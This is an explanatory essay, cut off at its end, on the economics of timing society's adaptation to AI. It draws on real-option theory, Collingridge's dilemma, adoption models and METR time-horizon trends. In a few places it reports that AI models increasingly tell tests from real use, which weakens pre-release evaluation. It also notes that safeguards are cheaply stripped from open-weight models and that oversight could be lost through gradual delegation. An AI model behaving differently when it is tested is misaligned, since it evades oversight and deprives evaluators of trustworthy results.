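# Whether adapting early to AI costs less than adapting late, and when delay stops being an option

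## What it means to adapt to AI, and what it means to delay

Adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means changing the rest of society so that an AI capability does less harm or more good, without changing the capability itself or how widely it has spread. For example, a bank adapts when it stops accepting a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of identity because software can now imitate voices, and a school adapts when it moves its essays into the exam room. Governments, firms and workers all face such adjustments, and much of their disagreement is about timing. Some want to start before the effects are clear, while others would rather wait until they know what they are adjusting to.

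The argument is hard to settle because AI has spread faster than knowledge of its effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, based on evidence from before December 2025. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act early but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting does not reliably produce that data, either. The survey found that AI models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability.

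### Changing AI, or changing what surrounds it

The definition above follows Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), who define adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. This separates adaptation from what they call capability-modifying interventions, which change what developers build or who can access it. Examples include training a model to refuse harmful requests and releasing it to a few customers first. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues' concept of adaptation also includes seizing benefits, though their paper deals only with harms.

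Their case for taking adaptation seriously starts with falling costs. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator who wants to stop a given level of capability from spreading therefore has to watch more and smaller developers, someday perhaps including private individuals. Safeguards also have limits. A small team can remove them at little cost from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Filters that block virology information to keep it from terrorists also prevent students from learning it.

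Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside limits on AI, and they worry that readers will take them to be calling those limits pointless. That doesn't follow from their argument, because a rule for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given date, may stay workable even as last year's capabilities become cheap.

They draw a causal chain to find where adaptation can act. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and a wider impact follows. Their running example is spear phishing, in which an email is written to trick one particular person into giving away a password or other access to a company's systems. A criminal uses a language model to generate such emails automatically and sends them to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The first harm is the break-in. The impact comes later, when he sells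 the stolen files to a foreign state that uses them to copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

Adaptation can interrupt this story in three places:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find.
- **Defence** accepts that the email will arrive and lowers the odds that it works, through staff training, warning software, or a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval.
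- **Remedy** accepts the break-in and limits what follows from it. The company can keep false documents on its servers among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what he has bought.

Responses can be hard to categorize. Courts punish phishers after the crime, but punishment counts as avoidance because the threat of it is meant to deter the crime. Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that a real case could be divided into steps in several equally good ways.

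A remedy acts last in the chain, but it has to be prepared before the harm occurs. The false documents, for example, have to be on the server before the thief arrives. Countries also have to prepare in advance. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a society could withstand AI-related harm. It separates a society's vulnerability (background conditions such as poor infrastructure) from its coping capacity (what it can use immediately after a shock) and its adaptive capacity (policies that change the situation over years). Stockpiled medicines count as coping capacity, since a country uses them after a biological attack, but it has to buy them before one. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they found several gaps but could not tell whether the country was adequately prepared, because nobody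 had defined adequate preparation. A government without that definition will also struggle to tell whether it is adapting too late.

Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation reactive when it responds to harm that has already appeared and proactive when it anticipates harm. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, adapted proactively when they funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. The response to smoking was reactive. Societies took decades to act after its consequences were widely understood, so a lack of facts does not explain that delay. There is an argument for delaying in order to learn but none for delaying out of inertia, though the two look the same from outside.

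### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of the timing problem comes from the British historian of science David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later generations could see these problems but found cars very hard to change.

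On Croy's account, Collingridge thought control gets harder because of interdependence. Other technologies grow up around the first one, and changing it means changing them. The result is usually called lock-in, a state in which a technology or a rule has become too hard to change because people have built so much around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on politics, because firms and users who profit from a technology organise to defend it. Rules can lock in too, which is what worries Bengio and colleagues about acting early. A government that regulates in time to prevent a technology from locking in may find its own rules hard to change later.

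Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to give up on prediction and favor what he called corrigible decisions, those whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his thought. They recover some of his other advice, such as keeping several technical options alive and preferring many small installations to a few enormous ones. Others still want to work on prediction. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests studying, as early as possible, the different futures a technology might bring and which rules people living in them would accept.

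The UCLA Law Review article reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the strong version of the dilemma, in which control always fails, is false. New technologies often do damage through familiar mechanisms, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators tend to start late, fail at first, and then catch up. The article cites estimates that American deaths from the pollution of coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Late action succeeded in this case, but the earlier deaths illustrate the harm that delay can do.

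The article counts catching up as success only where the damage stops short of sudden collapse or irreversible change. It finds risks hardest to manage when their causal mechanism is new, when they depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably has all of these features. Some of its harms, however, work in familiar ways, as with phishing emails written by AI, and for these the record of regulators who acted late is more reassuring.

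### Who delays, and what they delay

A response to AI, in the broad sense, is any deliberate step someone takes because of it: adopting it, protecting against it, making rules for it or slowing it down. The harm from delay, and who bears it, varies a good deal among these steps.

A firm that delays buying an AI system loses the gains from a year or two of use, but it can usually buy later, perhaps getting a better product at a lower price. If the same firm delays guarding against AI-written phishing, it saves money until an email works, and then its customers share the harm, or a whole country does if the firm makes arms. A worker who delays retraining bears most of the consequences personally and can't easily predict when the job will change. When a government decides whether to delay, the consequences fall almost entirely on other people, who are left exposed if it waits and live under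 the wrong rule if it hurries.

Delaying adaptation postpones protection, whereas slowing AI postpones the thing people need protection from and so gives everyone more time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for this reason. In a staged release, a company makes a system available to gradually wider groups. A government can also put off the decision to slow AI, so both kinds of delay can be involved.

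The motives also differ. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, described companies with every incentive to release more powerful systems and states more afraid of regulating too much than too little, since strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. It described most states as being in "wait-and-see mode" and called this rational for small countries, which will end up adopting larger countries' rules anyway.

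But a government can wait without learning anything. Economists call the expected gain from deciding later, when more is known, the option value of waiting, and a government that holds back only because its rivals do may not gain any. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that competition between states makes learning harder, because export controls, subsidies and security reviews push countries apart and distort what their regulators could have learned from one another. A government hoping to learn from its neighbours' experience may therefore learn less than it expected.

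### Three meanings of "too late"

People who call a measure too late may mean that it is now harder or more expensive than it would have been earlier. Cleaning up cars after millions of them are on the road is late in this sense. Automation may be another example. Bernardi and colleagues write that a major disruption of the labour market could bring mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. A measure that is late in this sense still works, and whether the delay was a mistake depends on what people saved or learned by waiting.

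A measure can also be too late because it will not be ready when people need it. Every measure has a lead time, the time from the decision to respond until the measure works. Suppose a water company needs eighteen months to replace its control systems and expects that in twelve months attackers will have a tool that breaks the old ones. Its latest start date, the last date on which it could begin and still finish in time, was six months ago. It should probably replace them anyway, since attacks will continue after the first, but it will be exposed for six months and needs a stopgap. Gaps like this often arise because decision-makers wait for strong evidence when the warning time is shorter than the lead time. Warning time is the time between the appearance of evidence strong enough to move decision-makers and the change itself.

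Some measures stop being possible after a certain point. Bengio and colleagues point out that no one can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flawed but widely used automated stock-trading tool. A regulator who steps in early, with little information, might prevent the damage, while one who waits to learn more may step in too late to have any effect. Both examples involve irreversibility, which is how hard it is to undo a step or the harm from not taking it. At the extreme is a point of no return, the date after which those who want to change the outcome have largely lost the power to do so. Bernardi and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which institutions hand over high-stakes decisions to AI systems, each for sensible reasons of efficiency, until people can no longer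 oversee them effectively.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Once a model's weights are public, no one can control its spread, but the arms manufacturer can still train its staff and the courts can still punish phishers. Nobody can assess the claim that "it is too late" without knowing what it is too late to do.

### Three attitudes to timing

One approach is to let markets and existing institutions adjust. Some adaptation happens unprompted, as when pedestrians learn to be careful around cars, and the Just Security article holds that existing laws can handle most uses of AI most of the time. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) adds that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace overreached. This approach is weakest when the harm falls on someone other than the person deciding.

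Another approach is to take precautions now, before the harm is proven, wherever it might be severe or permanent, and to accept that some will turn out to have been unnecessary. People who favor this approach fear the third kind of lateness more than they fear unnecessary rules.

The remaining approach is to build capacity now and decide later. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how prepared countries are for the possibility of AI systems that can feel, uses the scholar David Guston's idea of anticipatory governance, a society's capacity to manage new technologies while that is still possible. Bernardi and colleagues similarly aim for what they call resilience, the ability to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses worked. A recent version for lawmakers is called radical optionality.

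Flexibility may offer the best of both worlds, but it costs money. Croy objected to Collingridge that deciding how much of it to buy requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the forecast Collingridge thought impossible. Croy's answer is that foresight comes in degrees. In 1990 people could say a fair amount about what the electric car would do, whereas nobody in 1908 could say what the car would do to the world. He recommends including some corrigible options among those under development, but not requiring that all of them be corrigible, and he allows that a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable when a problem is pressing.

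## How to calculate whether waiting is worth its price

Croy objected to Collingridge that nobody can decide how much to spend on flexibility without some estimate of what mistakes will cost. Economists developed a method for making such estimates in the 1970s, for forests and roads. In its simplest form, it compares the cost of acting now with the cost of acting later, weighted by how likely the danger is and how much the decision-maker will learn in between.

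### The value of deciding later

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) both set out the idea. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If the planners cut down the trees and later learn how much people valued them, it will be too late to save them, but if they leave the forest standing, they can still build the road next year. Henry proved that planners who ignore this asymmetry take the irreversible step too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

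Their mistake is to replace an uncertain future value with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains this with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or in the next period. Development is permanent, and by the next period the owner will know what the land is worth in either use. An owner who works with averages picks whichever use looks better today. One who waits can pick whichever use turns out to be better, which is never worse on average and usually an improvement. The difference is the option value of waiting:

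E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here "develop" and "preserve" stand for the later benefits of each use, "max" is the larger of two values, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Fisher concedes that working with averages may seem irrational, but generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result for business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs 100 and has no resale value. It will earn 10 this year and then, with equal odds, either 15 or 5 every year forever, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now brings in earnings worth 110 on average, for a profit of 10, so the firm should build by the usual test. But a firm that waits a year can see what the earnings will be and build only if they are 15. It then gets a factory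 worth 165 for 100. Since that happens half the time, the average profit from waiting is 32.5 next year, or about 29.5 in today's money. That is almost three times the profit from building now, even though the firm gives up a year of income.

Fisher shows that the land problem and the factory problem are mathematically the same. He concludes that neither the right to postpone nor what the decision-maker learns by waiting has value without the other. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) turns this into a rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

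### When the harm cannot be undone

The reasoning that favors waiting before a permanent step counts against waiting when the harm is permanent. Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, distinguishes the sunk costs of a regulation from the "sunk benefits" of the damage it avoids. A power company that fits filters to its chimneys can't get its money back if the pollution proves less harmful than people feared, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases linger for many years even after drastic cuts in emissions, so a government that waits may also allow harm it can't undo. If it cuts emissions early and the danger proves small, it can let them rise again. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity that threatens irreversible damage.

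Both sides of a dispute about timing can claim to be keeping options open, and theory alone doesn't settle which claim is stronger. The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental policy the economic irreversibility (sunk costs and the political difficulty of changing a policy, among other things) is often larger than the environmental irreversibility. That favours waiting, though his work re-examines the result for cases with an avoidable tipping point beyond which the damage becomes permanent. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

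### A worked example

Suppose a country's hospitals fear that criminals will soon have an AI tool that can break into the hospitals' old software. Replacing the software now costs 10 and removes the danger. The hospitals estimate a 0.3 chance that the danger is real, in which case doing nothing would cause harm of 100. The expected harm from doing nothing is therefore 30, more than the 10 it costs to replace the software, so acting now is better than never acting.

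Waiting may be better still. Suppose a rushed replacement later would cost 20, and the hospitals will know by then whether the danger is real. They pay the 20 only if it is, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If they learn nothing by then, they spend the 20 anyway to avoid an expected harm of 30, and that is twice what replacement would have cost at the start.

Bernanke's rule gives the point at which waiting becomes worthwhile. Waiting costs the hospitals an extra 10, because the replacement becomes more expensive. Learning the truth is worth 14, because it cuts the expected cost of waiting from 20 to 6. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of learning the truth in time, multiplied by 14, exceeds 10. That chance must be above about 71%. The hospitals learn in time if their warning time is at least as long as their lead time.

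The result changes if the late response works less well. Suppose the danger does 30 of harm before the new software is running, which raises the total cost of a real danger to 50 for hospitals that waited. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, even if the hospitals are certain to learn whether the danger is real, so acting now is better. But they could spend 2 now on preparation, perhaps by testing the replacement on a few machines and signing a contract with a supplier. If that brings the total cost of responding late back down from 50 to 20, the expected cost of preparing and then waiting is 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.

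| Choice | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, late response works fully | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, respond anyway | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, 30 of harm gets through | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Prepare for 2, learn the truth | 22 | 2 | 8 |

Acting now costs C. With full learning, waiting costs an average of p × T, where p is the probability that the danger is real and T is the late total, meaning the cost of the late response plus any harm it doesn't prevent. Acting now is therefore cheaper when **the late total exceeds the early cost divided by the probability** (T > C ÷ p). For the hospitals, that limit is 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, so waiting is cheaper if the late total is 20, and acting now is cheaper if it is 50.

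People often disagree far more about the probability of the danger than about the costs, so it may help to calculate how likely the danger must be for acting now to beat waiting. With an early cost of 10 and a late total of 50, that threshold is 20%, so someone who puts the probability at 25% and someone who puts it at 80% can agree to act now. If the hospitals thought the danger less than 10% likely, acting now would cost more than never acting.

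The example assumes that early action is fully effective, which is generous given Collingridge's dilemma. If the hospitals pick the wrong software and 20 of harm still gets through, acting now costs 16, and waiting is again slightly cheaper at 15. Preparation also relies on learning the truth later, so it is worth little to an organisation that doesn't look for evidence. If the prepared late total of 20 is entirely the cost of the response, and the hospitals would have to pay it whenever they learned nothing, preparing beats acting now only if their chance of learning in time is above about 86%.

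### Does time teach, or does use?

The hospitals had a fixed chance of learning the truth. In practice, what people do affects what they learn. Two economic models of AI lead to nearly opposite recommendations because they make different assumptions about this effect.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there won't be one. In the model, society learns this at the same rate whether every industry has adopted the technology or none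 has.

An industry should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster times the chance of being stuck with the new technology times the lasting cost of being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if one is, and a 50% chance that an industry is stuck. They let the yearly damage range from one to five times an industry's output. With these numbers, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the switch should take about 40 years.

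If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because the technology's potential damage grows along with its usefulness, and because a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

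The long timetable depends heavily on the assumption that the new technology is at first no better than the old one, so early delay loses almost nothing. With the 2.6% figures, the switching condition implies that the least dangerous industry should wait about 18 years. If the new technology were 20% more productive from the beginning, the wait would be only about three years. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the numbers as a simple example and stress how uncertain the inputs are. They add that faster adoption could be right if regulation or something else can prevent misuse.

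Their argument about private firms depends less on the exact numbers. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, as when a social media platform profits from disinformation that harms everyone else. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct both problems, but a regulator would need to know a lot to set them. A uniform tax slows adoption everywhere but doesn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk looks low, and letting the others choose for themselves.

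The economist Joshua Gans replied to an earlier version of their paper in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He uses the term "lab learning" for their assumption that people can establish whether AI is safe without using it. In his main model, people discover harm only through use. If half the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first of two periods, there is a 50% chance that the harm shows, and if nobody adopts it, the chance is zero.

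Suppose, ignoring interest, that the technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does 4 of damage per period if it is harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If society can withdraw the technology after a bad first period, that limit rises to 40%, because withdrawal avoids the damage in the second. Learning is now a reason to adopt faster. Under lab learning, learning makes no difference to first-period adoption as long as withdrawal is possible.

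If withdrawal is impossible, Gans finds that learning through use pulls both optimists and pessimists towards the middle. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere adopts it in two thirds of the economy. At 26%, one who would otherwise have refused it tries it in just under half, in order to find out. Above roughly 29% the planner refuses altogether. (The thresholds printed in the 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips, and these figures follow from its payoff equations instead.)

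Which model applies depends on the harm. Laboratories can screen drugs and building materials because these behave much the same way in use as in the lab. Gans thinks laboratories will struggle where the outcome depends on how people react. For example, AI might demotivate students at first by making their work hard to assess, then help them later as a personal tutor, and a short trial would catch only the first effect. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to judge without real deployment. Bengio and colleagues find that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it even harder to learn about harms in the lab.

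Learning about AI's harms by using it is much harder to justify when the first clear sign of harm is the disaster itself. Gans mostly considers the kinds of harm that earlier information technologies also caused, such as lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity. He leaves out the concentration of power, and doubts that learning can guide policy on it at all. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution seems the better guide for an irreversible catastrophe, although we may learn very little just by waiting if nobody is studying the danger.

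The two views are also easier to reconcile for a single country than for the world. A country that delays can learn a great deal by watching other countries, but only because they are using the technology. Gans notes that knowledge spills across borders in this way, and that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning overall because everyone would rather let others go first.

In his newspaper-style essay *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that harms appear while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman name a similar idea, experiments in a few sectors, as a topic for future work. Gans also describes preparation as a form of insurance. One example is a library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, which would let people later tell genuine documents from AI forgeries. The library would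 have to exist before the forgeries do, because a time stamp added afterwards couldn't show that a record predates them. He finds that such measures partly replace learning by use, since a society that can limit a harm has less need to discover it quickly.

### When a delay is really an option

A share option is a contract that guarantees the buyer the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and the most the buyer can lose is what the option cost. A government or firm that delays its response to AI has no such contract, so the claim that waiting "keeps our options open" needs checking.

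In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), the business strategy scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal asked when a company's investments should count as real options. They considered firms that make a small first investment and plan to drop it if it goes badly. Few projects fail unmistakably, so managers keep spending while they look for another customer or technical fix. Adner and Levinthal argue that option reasoning works best when a firm sets the conditions for giving up in advance, even though it will then abandon some projects that might have succeeded. Companies that run AI pilots face this problem directly, whereas someone who delays a response has to make sure that they eventually start.

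Anyone who waits needs, first, a credible right to act later. In the hospital example, suppose the truth always comes out in time but a supplier shortage might make a late replacement impossible. Waiting then beats acting now only if there is a better than 83% chance that the replacement will still be available at its original price of 20. Acting later can also become impossible because there is no practical alternative. Gans warns that by the time an AI design proves harmful, developers may have developed it so far that switching to another is impractical, as happened with nuclear reactors whose designers had followed military priorities. He would fund rival designs early so that there is something to switch to.

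The loss from waiting also has to be bounded. If the harm to the hospitals could reach 1,000 instead of 100, the late response would need to be about 99% certain to be available for waiting to be worthwhile. A small doubt about whether a late response will still be possible therefore matters much more for a catastrophe than for an ordinary loss.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a rule that anyone who must eventually take a loss should keep postponing it while it grows more slowly than the rate at which they discount the future. Under this rule, a government that discounts at 5% a year would postpone a clean-up bill that grows by 3% a year, every year, forever. Tannira and Bettencourt call this a seemingly rational but ruinous course, familiar from runaway debt. The government can justify each year's delay, but each delay leaves a larger bill for the people who eventually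 pay.

Finally, information is worth something only if it might change a later decision. If the hospital managers would refuse to replace the software whatever they learned, their expected cost from waiting is 30, the same as doing nothing. A ministry that intends to "monitor developments" can show that it holds an option by naming who will decide, by when, and what evidence would make them act, and if it can't name these, it is probably just not acting.

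### Evidence from floods and storms

Supporters of early adaptation often cite climate and disaster policy, where measured returns are high. The Global Commission on Adaptation, an international group of political and business leaders, reported in *Adapt Now* (2019) that investments in climate resilience return $2 to $10 per dollar. The same year, the US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that the country saves $11 for each dollar spent on building to modern codes and $4 for each dollar spent on strengthening existing buildings. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness in the US prevents about $15 in damage.

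These ratios mostly compare preparing with not preparing, but the question here is whether to prepare now or later. In the hospital example, spending 10 now avoids an expected harm of 30, a ratio of three to one, but waiting was still cheaper when the hospitals were sure to learn the truth and could still respond fully. A high ratio shows that a measure is worth taking at some point. It is a reason to act now only if little useful information is expected, or if delay would make the measure more expensive or less effective.

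The numbers don't carry over to AI either. Engineers have long records of how often rivers flood and how houses fail in high winds, whereas the 0.3 in the hospital example is a guess, as any such figure for a new AI capability would be. Criminals, unlike floods, will also respond to a defence by trying another method. A flood wall built today will probably still be useful in thirty years, while a defence designed around this year's AI systems may stop being useful within two.

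The building figures suggest that designing protection in can be better value than adding it afterwards, and this may apply beyond buildings. But the figures come from different measures and different buildings, so the gap between $11 and $4 isn't a clean estimate of what delay costs. The comparison is most useful for AI where the harm takes a familiar form and the protection would also help against other threats. For example, hospitals that keep offline copies of their records can recover from a break-in whether or not AI was involved.

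Healy and Malhotra also found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness before one. A government whose voters respond this way has a reason to wait even when it has calculated that it should act.

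## Whether preparation takes longer than the warning lasts

A government that decides to wait also has to decide when to act. Waiting until the evidence is clear, which is the usual plan, fails when preparation takes longer than the warning lasts. The water company, for example, needed eighteen months to prepare and had twelve months' warning.

### The timing test

A planner who can't count on a warning can use a forecast instead. Let F(x) be the chance that the change has arrived by time x. A measure begun at time t with a lead time of L is ready at t + L, so the chance that the measure comes too late is F(t + L). Each further month of delay raises that chance by the probability that the change arrives in the month after t + L.

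Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous capability has a 5% chance of arriving within one year, 15% within two, 30% within three, 45% within four and 57% within five. For a measure that takes three years, the results are:

| Start | Ready | Chance of being late | Average time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | In 3 years | 30% | 4 months |
| In 1 year | In 4 years | 45% | 9 months |
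| In 2 years | In 5 years | 57% | 15 months |

The last column is an average in which a measure that is ready in time counts as zero months unprotected. In general, a month's delay adds F(t + L) months to that average.

In this example, the capability has only a 5% chance of arriving in the coming year, but that is a poor reason to wait a year. Waiting raises the chance of being late by 15 percentage points, because the measure would then also be late if the capability arrived in the fourth year. Even if the coming year passes without the capability arriving, a measure begun then has a 42% chance of being late, assuming the planner has learned nothing else.

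If being late costs 100, the first year of delay costs 15 on average, so waiting is worthwhile only if the planner saves or learns something worth more than that. Planners can also shorten the lead time. If cheap groundwork would cut it from three years to one, they could do the groundwork now, start the rest in two years with two more years of evidence, and still face only a 30% chance of being late.

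Cryptographers have long used a similar test. A large enough quantum computer would break much of the encryption that now protects banks and state secrets. Michele Mosca's *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers* (2018) compares three lengths of time: how long an organisation's data must stay secret (x), how long it takes to change the encryption (y), and how long until such a computer exists (z). If x + y is greater than z, the organisation is already in trouble. A hospital that must keep records secret for ten years, needs seven years to change its systems and expects the computer in fifteen should have started two years ago.

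Mosca includes x, the time information has to stay safe, because spies can copy encrypted files today and read them once they have a quantum computer that can decrypt them. Some AI harms can also expose information released years earlier. For example, someone who posts anonymously now could be identified if a later system can recognise their writing style. In such cases the chance of being late is F(t + x + y), so the latest start date is earlier by x.

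The switch to new encryption also shows how slow a well-understood job can be. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a quantum computer would break today's codes. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for replacements in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. The US government aims to complete most of the switch by 2035.

### How quickly AI is improving

Nobody has a reliable F for AI, so people build one from trends. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how the original 2025 study measured very different tasks on this one scale. Some were snippets of software work that take a person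 one to thirty seconds, and others were research problems on which experts can make progress over eight hours.

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. Its revised series, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The forecasting group AI Futures Project used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revised series, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

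These differences matter a lot for a measure that takes three years to complete. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Reaching a horizon of 160 hours, or a month of work for a person, would take five doublings. That is 35 months at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, 20 months if the doubling time is four months, and 15 months if it is 89 days. A three-year measure begun on the day of the release would be completed a month late at the slowest rate and 21 months late at the fastest.

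The choice of success rate matters just as much. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the same model's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. A month-long task is about eight and a half doublings beyond that, which would take 34 months even if the horizon doubled every four months. The right success rate for a planner to use depends on whether the danger requires an AI that usually succeeds or one that succeeds occasionally. A criminal who can try a thousand times can use a much less reliable AI than a company that wants to replace its accountants.

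The measurements are also getting less reliable as the models improve. METR's range for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours, which it attributed to noise from limited test data. When it revised its tasks, its central estimate rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. By May 2026 it could estimate Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours", and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A planner waiting for a horizon of, for example, 100 hours before acting would have no reliable way to tell when a model had reached it.

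AI may not have a single horizon to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, 50% horizons would reach years to decades on software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability on the same jobs, it predicted horizons closer to hours or days. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, looked for other ways to forecast, partly because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

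### The comparison with epidemics

People who want early action sometimes compare AI to an epidemic, in which a short delay multiplies the problem. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it becomes eight times as long during a year's delay.

In an epidemic the harm itself doubles, so a health ministry that acts three doublings late starts with eight times as many sick people. With AI, the length of task a model can do doubles, and there is no general rule for estimating damage from task length.

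Suppose one kind of fraud takes a skilled person half an hour and another takes a week. A model with a five-hour horizon can already attempt the short one, and another year of progress may do little to make it worse. The model can't attempt the long one until its horizon has doubled three times, and the harm from that fraud then goes from almost nothing to something large. The eightfold rise in capability therefore overstates the growth in harm from the short fraud and understates it for the long one. Victims can also use the same models to detect fraud, whereas the growth of a virus doesn't help anyone treat patients.

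The comparison is still a useful warning about intuition, because people tend to judge a danger by what they can see today, which is a bad guide after three doublings. The comparison supports finding out which harmful tasks current models can't quite do yet, and preparing for those.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important recent evidence on speed comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI is already speeding up AI development. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team looked at results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

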